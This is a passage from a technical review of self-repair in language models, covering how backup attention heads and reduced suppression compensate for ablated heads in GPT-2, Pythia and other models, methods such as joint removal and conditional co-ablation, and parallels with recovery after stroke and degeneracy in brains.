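$H$ is the harm, the fall in the logit difference. $D$ is the deficit, the direct contribution that the experimenter removed. $R$ is the release, the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less than before. $B$ is the backup response, the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers. $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In the invented example at the start of this section, $H$ = 2 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8.

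The equation is true by construction, because $N$ is defined as the remainder after the other terms. Gupta and colleagues measure every component's contribution using the intact model's divisor, so that a change in the divisor isn't counted as a change in a head.

GPT-2 XL made up 0.97 logits after losing its ten strongest retrieval heads. Release contributed 0.32 (roughly 33%) and the backup response 0.51 (53%), which leaves about 0.14 (14%) for normalisation. If we leave normalisation out, as McDougall and colleagues did, release accounts for 39% of the repair, the same as in GPT-2 small. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the two studies removed different numbers of heads by different methods.

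Release can restore only what the copy-suppression heads were subtracting, which in the intact GPT-2 XL was 0.41 logits. Removing ten heads released more than three quarters of that. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 removed heads it made the loss slightly worse.

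More than half of the repair therefore came from components that might be substitutes. But the backup response also includes MLP layers, so it counts neurons that merely subtract less. It is also a net figure, so an increase in one head's contribution can be offset by a decrease in another's. The 0.51 figure could therefore overstate or understate the amount of takeover.

### Why do larger models repair less?

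To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues estimated what happens when each loses a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M adds back about 0.55, so the right name ends up slightly further ahead than before. Pythia-12B adds back only about 0.12, so the right name's lead shrinks by about 0.38.

Much of the difference comes from the release of suppression, which offsets about 73% of the deficit in the 410M model but only a little over 10% in the 12B model. The smaller model also has more suppression to release. In the intact models, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits at 410M and 0.2 at 12B.

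The experiments with a deficit of about 0.8 logits, which also included the intermediate sizes, show a less regular pattern. The table splits the backup response into the parts from heads and from MLP layers. All figures are in logits, and a negative figure means the response made the loss worse.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
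| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The three smallest models all recover fully. The 410M model does so mostly by suppressing less, while in the 1B and 1.4B models other heads add enough to make up for nearly all of the loss or more. Only the 1B and 1.4B models look like cases of takeover. From 2.8B upwards, every response is small. The reduction in suppression shrinks abruptly after 410M and the contribution from other heads after 1.4B, rather than both declining steadily. With only one trained model per size, it would be rash to attribute both changes to size alone.

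In the larger models, individual heads may change a good deal even though the net figures are small. At 12B, the other heads together added only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 most responsive ones at their normal output, the loss grew by 0.30. They suggest that some heads help more while others help less, so that the changes partly cancel, but they have not tested this. When they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed, the three largest models lost more than the original deficit. In the 2.8B model, the loss was 1.77 logits, compared with a deficit of 0.89. Holding heads fixed evidently also affects later components, so the test shows that the adjustments protect the answer but not how much each head contributes by itself.

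Another of their experiments raises a problem for the account of backup heads in GPT-2 small. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but not from the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected, but the backup heads hardly responded or contributed slightly less. Backup heads in Pythia therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the network. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues traced the backup heads' behaviour to the name movers' output. Ahmad and colleagues supported this by finding that the heads that responded most to the name movers were those whose attention the name movers' output could influence most, judging by the weights. The results may conflict because the two model families differ.

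Gupta and colleagues checked for the same decline in release across four OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The share of the deficit left after release grew with size, and in the largest model the copy-suppression heads made the loss slightly worse. But this comparison covers only release, and in a separate test even the largest OPT model repaired a substantial part of the damage. Their low-precision experiment is better evidence that the overall loss grows with size in OPT. In Llama 3.1 8B they again found release, a backup response and a normalisation effect, but one model isn't enough to confirm a trend.

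Their proposed explanation is that larger models are more specialised in how they form the answer. They estimated the logit difference after each layer by treating the residual stream there as if it were final. In the four smaller Pythia models, the difference rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. Smaller models may overshoot and rely on suppression to correct the excess, while larger ones may need less correction and so have less suppression to release.

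Gupta and colleagues followed the overshoot and the suppression during training in four models and found that the two broadly developed together. This is suggestive, but it could have another cause, and they did not test this hypothesis by intervening. The overshoot also depends on the measure. When they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model.

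McDougall and colleagues offer almost the opposite explanation. They found weaker copy-suppression heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour over more of them. Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads in every Pythia model, whatever its size, so their release figures could include suppression by further heads under "other heads". But that column is small in the larger models too, so spreading alone would not explain why those models repair less, unless opposing changes hide the spreading.

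Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis is about how a model forms its answer, not whether individual heads have narrow jobs. Still, if more specialised models do repair less, a sceptic could reasonably take extensive repair as a sign that a model is less specialised.

### Iterative inference

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves a provisional guess, so a later head can do work that an earlier one left undone. This would make takeover a normal part of prediction. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text with no ablation, so they do more than stand in for ablated heads. When the backup heads received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names in the Mary-and-John task as well. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, but the experiment is itself a large ablation because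 it bypasses everything between them.

The heads that respond to their own output further support the hypothesis, but at most for some heads. The head in GPT-2 medium contributed less as it received more of its own output, up to five times the normal strength. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some did both.

Early layers seem to make rough guesses. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the leading predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that suit the context. This supports the idea of a rough guess, but not the further claim that several layers can do the same job. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as further evidence for iterative inference. That is reasonable if something else explains self-repair, but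 circular if iterative inference is itself the explanation.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes small transformers that refine an estimate layer by layer but cannot compensate for a missing layer. On artificial tasks where the correct probabilities are known, removing any single layer made the errors in the models' probabilities more than ten times larger. The iterative inference hypothesis therefore predicts self-repair only if layers also overlap in what they can do. Large language models may have room for such overlap that small models trained on one task lack.

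Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in most model families, which is evidence of correction in intact models. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair.

They suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next suppresses those that don't fit. At "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the earlier digits to keep only "million". They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, much of the suppression that disappears after an ablation normally removes wrong guesses.

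### Recovery from corrupted input

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that the Hydra effect protects models against damage that never occurs in use. But damaged text is common, since people misspell words and scanning software leaves some out. If the same mechanisms help with both kinds of damage, self-repair would be less puzzling.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger, ten-layer model still gave the right answer about half the time when 40% of the numbers in a sequence were corrupted. Five large language models also often answered correctly when words were missing, replaced or misspelt.

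To find out where recovery happens, Garg and Beck ran the ten-layer model on a corrupted sequence and restored the normal internal values at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring the intact positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction.

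They also removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer at a time. Accuracy stayed close to normal when averaged over the layers they tested, and they conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The average could hide a large drop in accuracy for one layer. The result is also hard to interpret because of self-repair, since heads in other layers may have compensated for the ones they removed.

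Garg and Beck rightly treat recovery from corrupted input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A number sequence repeats its rule many times, so a model can lose several numbers and still work out the next one. Because the spare information is in the text, no component has to replace another. The original training used only clean sequences, so it can't have rewarded recovery directly. Recovery must be a by-product of learning to continue sequences, much as Rushing and Nanda suspect that self-repair is a by-product of learning to predict text. Further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted did strengthen recovery. The ten-layer model then tolerated 90% corruption at the same level of accuracy, and its performance on clean sequences hardly changed.

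A more direct test would be to misspell "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences and see whether the backup heads in an intact GPT-2 small then do more of the copying. If they did, they would be useful on ordinary, imperfect text, which could explain why they survived training.

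## Removing heads together to expose hidden backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small because they removed all three name movers at once. If they had removed the model's 144 heads one at a time, they would probably have overlooked the backups and underrated the name movers, because removing one head changes little when another can do its job.

### How two heads can interact

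Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits, and two heads, A and B, contribute to the lead. The table shows how many logits the lead shrinks by in three invented cases.

| How the heads are related | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Each adds its own share | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

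The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses don't account for:

$$I_{AB} = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B$$

If either head is enough on its own, the drops from removing each separately add up to 0.2 logits, but removing both causes a drop of 2.0, so the interaction is 1.8. The interaction is also the change in B's importance once A is gone. Removing B then causes a drop of 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 logits, which is its original 0.1 plus the interaction of 1.8. If each head needs the other, removing B has no effect once A is gone, because removing A already causes the full drop.

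Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases OR, ADDER and AND gates. When they mapped the connections GPT-2 small uses for the Mary-and-John task, they found that OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combine heads with different functions. We would expect this if heads in the same group can cover for one another.

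*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects the problem to an old one in the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, two causes both act and either would be enough, as when two people push a car that each could move alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and the other would have produced it otherwise, as when a guard locks a door that a second guard would have locked if the first had forgotten. The paper treats backup heads as a case of preemption. In both situations, the outcome would have been the same without one of the causes, so asking only what would have happened without it can't distinguish them.

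### Removing a head and restoring it

One remedy is to reverse the experiment. A researcher runs the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, which gives it no reason to prefer "Mary", and then replaces one head's output with that head's output on the original sentence. If either of two heads is enough on its own, restoring one should bring back most of the effect.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested both removing and restoring heads in GPT-2 small. Removing one of the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, but restoring the same head raised it by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads by the effect of restoring them, but between 15th and 128th by the effect of removing them.

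Restoration has the opposite weakness. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are useful only if other heads act on their output, so restoring one of them alone has almost no effect. These heads ranked between 19th and 139th by restoration, although all were in the top 26 by removal. Chen and colleagues show that this follows from the logic of the gates, because removal finds all the parts of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate, and restoration does the reverse. They therefore recommend combining the two.

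### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They first tested whether their circuit of 26 heads could do the task with all the other heads ablated, and it achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ will see it perform perfectly, although the model uses both.

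They therefore added a completeness criterion. If we remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the model, $C$ is the proposed circuit and $K$ is any set of components from that circuit. The score should be small for every $K$. In the example, removing all of $C_1$ leaves nothing in the proposed circuit, but the model still answers correctly because it has $C_2$. The score is therefore large, which shows that the proposed circuit omitted $C_2$.

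A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to test. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. The mismatch of 3.09 logits appeared only when they built sets by repeatedly adding the component that increased the score most. The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups, the suppressing heads and a few others. On its own, it came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit did much worse than the 26-head circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the two did about equally badly when they searched for the worst case. Adding the backups and other heads therefore made the account more complete for removals that a researcher might think of, but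 hardly more complete for the most damaging ones.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a group of heads whose function is already known. They remove this primary group and look for heads that matter more than before. They call the method conditional co-ablation and score each remaining head $u$ by

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid \text{primary heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{intact model})$$

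where $E$ measures how much the model's predictions change when they ablate $u$. It covers the whole vocabulary but gives more weight to likely tokens, so the researcher need not know the right answer. The subtraction keeps a head from scoring highly merely because it is always important.

If we use the loss of logits in the table as a simpler measure and treat A as the primary head, B's score equals the interaction between them. The score is 1.8 if either head is enough, 0 if each adds its own share and −2.0 if each needs the other. With three primary heads, B can interact with each of them, with each pair and with all three together. Removing all three at once captures the total effect of these interactions without measuring each one. Testing the remaining 141 heads in GPT-2 small this way takes 283 ablation runs over the test sentences.

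Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups leave no trace in the usual measurements on an intact model. A simplified version of their example is

$$\text{logit} = \text{base} + q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and $b$ is the activity of a backup head. Both $b$ and the activity of an irrelevant head, which does not appear in the formula, are 1 in the intact model. As long as $q$ is 1, the last term is zero whatever the value of $b$. Removing either head changes nothing, and neither does a small change in its activity. Once the primary heads are gone, the backup supplies the entire missing logit and the irrelevant head still supplies nothing. A head's activity, the effect of ablating it and the output's sensitivity to it therefore can't tell the two apart.

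The proof covers only these three measurements, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup from its weights, from where it attends or from how its activity varies with that of other heads. It also assumes that the backup is dormant, but the real backups together add 0.57 logits in the intact model.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues measure how well a score picks out the eight known backup heads using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen head that isn't one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time and 0.665 for the best standard method that uses only the intact model. But only four of the eight heads it scored highest were known backups.

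Less standard measurements on the intact model did about as well. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attended to "Mary" gave 0.96. A researcher who knows what to look for can therefore find the backups in the intact model. But heads that are active together do not necessarily work together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads in this way, then removed each group and compared the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. In two ordinary models, removing the groups did more damage than removing random heads, but in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parts for each token, removing the group improved the predictions.

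Removing the name movers and backups together in GPT-2 small shows how much the separate removals conceal. Gong and colleagues started from a logit difference of 2.57 and report these losses:

| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group seems almost dispensable when removed alone, but removing both causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. Similarly, damage to two brain areas can cause a greater deficit than the separate injuries would suggest.

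With all eleven heads removed, the right name keeps about half of its lead, and the model still prefers it on 71% of the sentences. Components other than the backups evidently respond too. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the combined contribution of the 133 heads outside these eleven rose from −0.77 to +0.39. This increase of 1.16 logits slightly exceeds the backups' increase of 1.11, though some of it comes from heads that suppress the right name less.

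The name movers had contributed 2.52 logits directly, but removing them lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up about 2.24. When Gong and colleagues also froze the backups at their normal output, the model lost a further 0.57 logits. By this rough calculation, the backups' response accounts for a quarter of the repair. The freezing test can't identify backups by itself, because freezing eight heads chosen by another method, none of them known backups, lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

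Vaidyanathan and colleagues question whether all eight heads are really backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers are present. Other backups do become more important when the name movers are removed. The effect of one grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These figures are total effects, so a head's direct contribution could grow without the figure increasing, if other components made up for the head's removal. But the heads most like name movers may also work alongside them all the time, rather than in reserve.

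The others may not be dormant either. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, and the average drop from removing a backup grew from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is almost linear, with no point at which the backups switch on. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that the connection between the two groups is already active in the intact model.

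### Joint removal in other models

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger gap between separate and joint removal. Ye trained small transformers with four layers of four heads to sort numbers, then removed components that appeared far more important by a common gradient-based measure than by ablation. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten models, separate removals slightly improved accuracy on average, but joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero.

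Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than the separate results predict. This figure is not comparable with the 1.9 for GPT-2 small because it divides the joint loss by the average separate loss, not by the sum. Ye also selected these components partly because removing them individually did little harm, which keeps the average low.

Measuring accuracy can also make heads look redundant when their effects add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines what models do when a picture contradicts what they have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, no single removal changed the answer. But single removals did narrow the original answer's lead, by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. Removing a head that adds a little to a large lead may not change the answer, even if no other head takes over its work. Ye counted only whole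 sequences as right or wrong, so part of the gap in that study could have the same explanation.

Removing heads together can also do less damage than the separate removals suggest. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* compares the five strongest induction heads in each model with a wider group of connected heads that includes them. In four models, removing the whole group caused a far smaller loss than the sum of the losses from removing only the five and removing only the rest. The two sets may depend on each other, so that removing either already disables much of what the other does.

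In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by removing only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other heads add 1.44 to this difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. A head's contribution depends on which other heads are working, so it is risky to infer its function from any single ablation.

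### How far the method carries over

The evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups comes mainly from the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, because it is the only circuit in the study with a known set of backups. For a broader test, Gong and colleagues removed name movers, inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads in turn, using three forms of text for each. They then froze each remaining head separately to measure how much of the repair depended on it, and compared this with the head's score.

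The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so there is probably a real but weak relationship. It was 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but only 0.07 for inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. Most heads probably do very little repair, so their order would be largely noise, which lowers the correlation. Even so, a high score is poor evidence that any particular head does repair.

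They also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading systems. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that scored highest. This did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing them with the next ten induction heads in only five. The experiment shows that the score finds heads that matter to the task, but it doesn't show that those heads are backups.

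### Do backups respond to a particular loss?

The backup heads might react to any large enough damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth and in how much removing them hurt the task and changed the model's predictions. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC for the eight backups fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

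Removing heads with other known jobs gave mixed results. Removing induction heads did more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers, yet the AUC was only 0.36. Removing inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.69, perhaps because the name movers depend on them and become much less useful without them. Removing just one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but removing all three along with four unrelated heads lowered it to 0.74.

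Heads that become more important after the loss of the name movers, and much less so after other losses, look more like backups for one function than a general reserve. We would expect this pattern if copying names is a distinct function with its own specialists. If the same heads became more important after any serious damage, a sceptic could say that work simply shifts to whichever heads remain.

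The random sets are a weaker control than they seem, because three heads chosen at random probably share no function and may have no backups to reveal. A stronger test would remove two groups of heads with different known functions and check whether a different set of backups compensates for each loss. The induction result provides half of the evidence for this, since the name-copying backups did not compensate, but Gong and colleagues did not identify a separate set that did.

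Specificity doesn't settle the dispute with Ahmad and colleagues either. A head whose weights make it oppose the name movers would also respond to their removal but not to most other damage. Specificity alone therefore can't show that a backup performs the name movers' function after their removal.

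## Recovery and compensation in damaged and disrupted brains

Neurologists faced the problem of hidden backups long before anyone removed a head from a transformer. A person who can't name everyday objects in the week after a stroke may name them without trouble a year later. Perhaps another part of the brain has taken over, or what survives of the damaged area has relearned the task. The damaged area may also never have done the job, and the early difficulty may have come from exhaustion. The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea of degeneracy to such cases in *Degeneracy and Cognitive Anatomy* (2002). Price also co-wrote four of the studies below, so the use of the idea in those studies is not independent support for it.

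### Two routes to the same word

*Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) uses reading aloud to explain degeneracy. A reader can pronounce "mint" by recognising the whole word or by working through its letters, and someone who loses the first ability can fall back on the second. But spelling rules alone would make "pint" rhyme with "mint", and whole-word recognition doesn't help with an invented word such as "vint". A clinician who tests only regular words such as "mint" might therefore wrongly conclude that a patient has recovered completely.

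The routes need not be separate all the way. They may share some components, and damage to a shared component would then block both.

### Damage in two places

If either of two systems can do a job, damage to both should cause a far greater deficit than the sum of the deficits from damaging each alone. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, call this effect superadditive and attribute it to degeneracy. A person can still lift a cup after injuring one hand, but not after injuring both. Researchers find the same interaction when they remove name movers and backup heads together.

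Animal studies provide some clear cases of compensation. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanently losing either area impairs eye movements only temporarily, while losing both causes lasting impairment. *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions of Nucleus Uvaeformis* reports a similar pattern in zebra finches after damage to a nucleus involved in song. Birds with damage on one side recovered most of their song in less than 15 days, but birds with damage on both sides still sang badly after 35 days. The left and right nuclei are presumably close copies, so this looks more like redundancy than degeneracy. However, the order of syllables had changed slightly in the recovered birds, which suggests that one nucleus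 can't do quite everything that two can.

The best figures for humans come from *Object Naming After Thalamic Damage* (Zhang, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which studied 550 people at least six months after a left-hemisphere stroke. Each person tried to name 24 pictures of common objects, and 284 of them (52%) had anomia, an impaired ability to find names. Anomia was associated with damage in a temporoparietal region towards the back of the hemisphere and in a deeper region that includes the insula (a fold of cortex) and SLF-III (a bundle of nerve fibres).

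The table gives the share of patients with anomia for two pairs of sites. The last column is the sum of the extra risks associated with each site alone. That column and the 23% figure come from the study's patient counts.

| Pair of sites | Neither damaged | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Both, if the risks simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporoparietal region, deeper region | 11% | 66% | 42% | 78% | 96% |
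| SLF-III, insula | 23% | 26% | 28% | 63% | 31% |

As predicted, damage to either SLF-III or the insula alone hardly raises the risk, but damage to both raises it to twice what the separate risks would suggest. The larger pair does not fit the prediction, because its combined risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. Zhang and colleagues correctly report that damage to both regions is worse than damage to one, but that is a much weaker finding than a superadditive effect.

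Even the result for SLF-III and the insula could partly reflect lesion size. Strokes don't damage neighbouring sites independently, and a stroke that damages both is probably larger than one that damages a single site. The second row also covers only 118 patients, in groups of 18 to 51. An experimenter who ablates heads avoids both problems, because they can remove the same two heads separately and together, on the same sentences.

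Neurologists can also overlook a region for much the same reason that researchers overlook backup heads. When Zhang and colleagues searched all 550 scans for damage associated with anomia, they found only the temporoparietal region. They found the deeper region only after excluding patients with more than slight damage to the first. If damage to either region can leave people unable to name things, patients whose difficulty comes from one region weaken the statistical evidence for the other.

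### Naming without the thalamus

The study focused on the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with much of the cortex. The thalamus is active when healthy people name things, and in earlier studies 12% to 19% of people with thalamic strokes had anomia, usually soon after the stroke. Zhang and colleagues expected a typical case of degeneracy, in which losing the thalamus would do no lasting harm by itself but would worsen the effects of other damage.

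As expected, none of the 14 patients whose damage was confined to the thalamus had anomia, typically more than two years after the stroke. But contrary to expectation, thalamic damage made no detectable difference to patients who also had other damage. Among those with damage to both SLF-III and the insula, 65% of the 40 whose damage extended to the thalamus and a neighbouring structure had anomia, compared with 55% of the 11 whose damage did not. With so few patients, this difference could easily be chance.

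Comparing the groups without accounting for stroke size would have given the opposite impression. Strokes were about nine times as large in patients with damage to the thalamus and other areas as in those whose thalamus was intact, and anomia affected 73% of the first group and only 32% of the second.

The 14 patients are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because even if 15% of people with thalamic strokes developed anomia and none recovered, a group of 14 would contain no case about one time in ten. Their damage was also slight, typically about 6.5% of the left thalamus. The remaining tissue may have been enough for naming, which would be redundancy, or another network may have taken over. Zhang and colleagues add that the thalamus may matter only in demanding conditions, such as naming under time pressure, and that early anomia may come from fatigue or low mood after a stroke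 rather than from the damage.

Transformer researchers can measure a head's direct effect before removing it. If the answer is unchanged after they remove a head that was contributing 2 logits, something must have made up for the loss. But nobody can say how much a patient's thalamus contributed to naming before a stroke, so if naming is unimpaired, the thalamus may have contributed nothing that needed replacing.

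### A simulated recovery

Sajid and colleagues simulated a person who hears one of five words and has to repeat it. The simulation contains a preferred system and a slightly less precise alternative. It infers which system to rely on from what it hears and from feedback on its answers. The researchers damaged it in four ways and ran each version for 1,000 trials.

| Damage | Able to relearn? | Correct answers |
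|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100% |
| Preferred system disconnected | No | 54% |
| The same, with damage inside the alternative system | Yes | 29% |
| Both systems partly disconnected | No | About 43% |
| The same, with damage inside the systems | Yes | Fewer still |

In the first damaged version, accuracy fell sharply over the first 50 trials, then recovered and settled at about 51% by the 400th. The simulation recovered without any change to its connections, by switching from its usual system, which no longer worked, to the other one. This makes it the brain model closest to self-repair. But the switch depended on feedback from earlier trials. A transformer gets no feedback on its answer during a forward pass, and its backup heads respond the first time it processes a sentence.

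Two of the damaged versions could relearn. The one whose preferred system was disconnected relearned slowly and incompletely, and only within the alternative system, because the preferred system was too badly damaged to learn anything.

Sajid and colleagues conclude that partial damage to both systems is worse than the complete loss of one, because the simulation then can't determine which system to use. Their settings make this hard to judge. When they disconnected the preferred system, they left the alternative's precision at 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they partially damaged both systems, they set the precision of each to 0.1. Two nearly useless systems would probably do worse than one good one even if the simulation could determine which to use.

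### Recovery after stroke and spare capacity

Real recovery from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, usually takes much longer and may involve different areas at different times. Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production*, describe an influential study of patients with mild aphasia who recovered well. A few days after the stroke, their left hemispheres responded to speech far less than normal. At two weeks, both hemispheres were more active, with peak activity on the right. Months later, the peak had moved back to the left. *Etiology of language network changes during recovery of aphasia after stroke* likewise links improvement over the first year to rising activity in an area of the left temporal lobe.

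Researchers disagree about what the right hemisphere does in the meantime. It may be doing useful work, or it may be more active simply because the left hemisphere no longer inhibits it. The answer matters for treatment, since some experimental therapies stimulate the right hemisphere and others try to suppress it. Patients with aphasia get worse if they have a second stroke on the right, which suggests that the right hemisphere was doing useful work. Support for the other view comes from the finding that the best recoveries go with activity on the left. But Chang and Lambon Ralph note that people with small strokes have both milder aphasia and more of the left hemisphere still available to be active. They also doubt that a healthy brain would use energy throughout life to suppress one of its own regions.

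The same question arises for transformers, where a head may add to the right answer after an ablation or merely suppress it less. Researchers can tell which by measuring each head's direct effect, but a brain scan shows only that an area is more active, not whether the activity helps.

Variable neurodisplacement is an alternative to degeneracy as an account of recovery. The name comes from variable displacement in car engines, where a few cylinders shut down when the driver doesn't need full power. On this theory, the brain saves energy by holding down part of a network when a task is easy. It uses the spare capacity for harder tasks, and can keep that capacity running at a higher level permanently after damage. Chang and Lambon Ralph point out that both accounts could be true. In degeneracy, a structurally different network takes over, perhaps one that normally does something else, whereas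 in neurodisplacement the surviving parts of the same network do more of what they were already doing.

Chang and Lambon Ralph built a small neural network with a left and a right pathway and trained it to repeat words. They split the same total number of units between the pathways in five ways, from 15 on the left and 75 on the right to the reverse. Every version learned the task about equally well, and the pathway with more units did more of the work. They therefore see the two hemispheres as unequal parts of one system, and recovery as further training of whatever capacity remains. If the left hemisphere normally has most of the capacity, the right can't relearn everything after a large stroke on the left, but the left can easily take over the work of a damaged right.

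The energy argument doesn't apply to attention heads, because a transformer computes every head's output on every pass, however little the head contributes. But the pattern fits the backup heads in GPT-2 small fairly well, because they already contribute in the intact model and become steadily more important as the name movers weaken. If the comparison holds, the backups should also contribute more in an intact model when a sentence makes the right name harder to find. Nobody seems to have tested this.

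### One rhythm from different circuits

Degeneracy can occur without any damage. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons produces a steady rhythm that drives part of the stomach. A pacemaker neuron, electrically coupled to two others, sets the pace for two kinds of follower neurons. Bernard describes how Eve Marder and colleagues simulated two versions of this circuit with very different ion channels and connection strengths and got nearly the same rhythm from both. Recordings from living animals confirmed that circuits with different properties can produce the same rhythm. Warming the animals revealed some of these differences, because the rhythm stayed stable in some animals but not in others.

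Human brains may vary in a similar way. Two people could read a list of regular words equally well, one relying mostly on whole-word recognition and the other on spelling, and their brain scans would differ. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, observes that different studies of the same task have often found different patterns of activity, and that researchers tended to blame their methods. Some of the inconsistency may have reflected real differences between people. Bernard illustrates the danger of averaging over such differences with an imprecise machine that calculates the square root of 4. Half its answers are close to 2 and half are close to −2, so their average is close to 0, which is not a square root of 4.

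However, such variation is poor evidence for backups. Each crab has one working circuit, and its neighbour's different settings don't give it a spare. Bernard suggests that a circuit that loses one kind of ion channel might gradually shift to settings like the neighbour's, but this would reorganise the same neurons.

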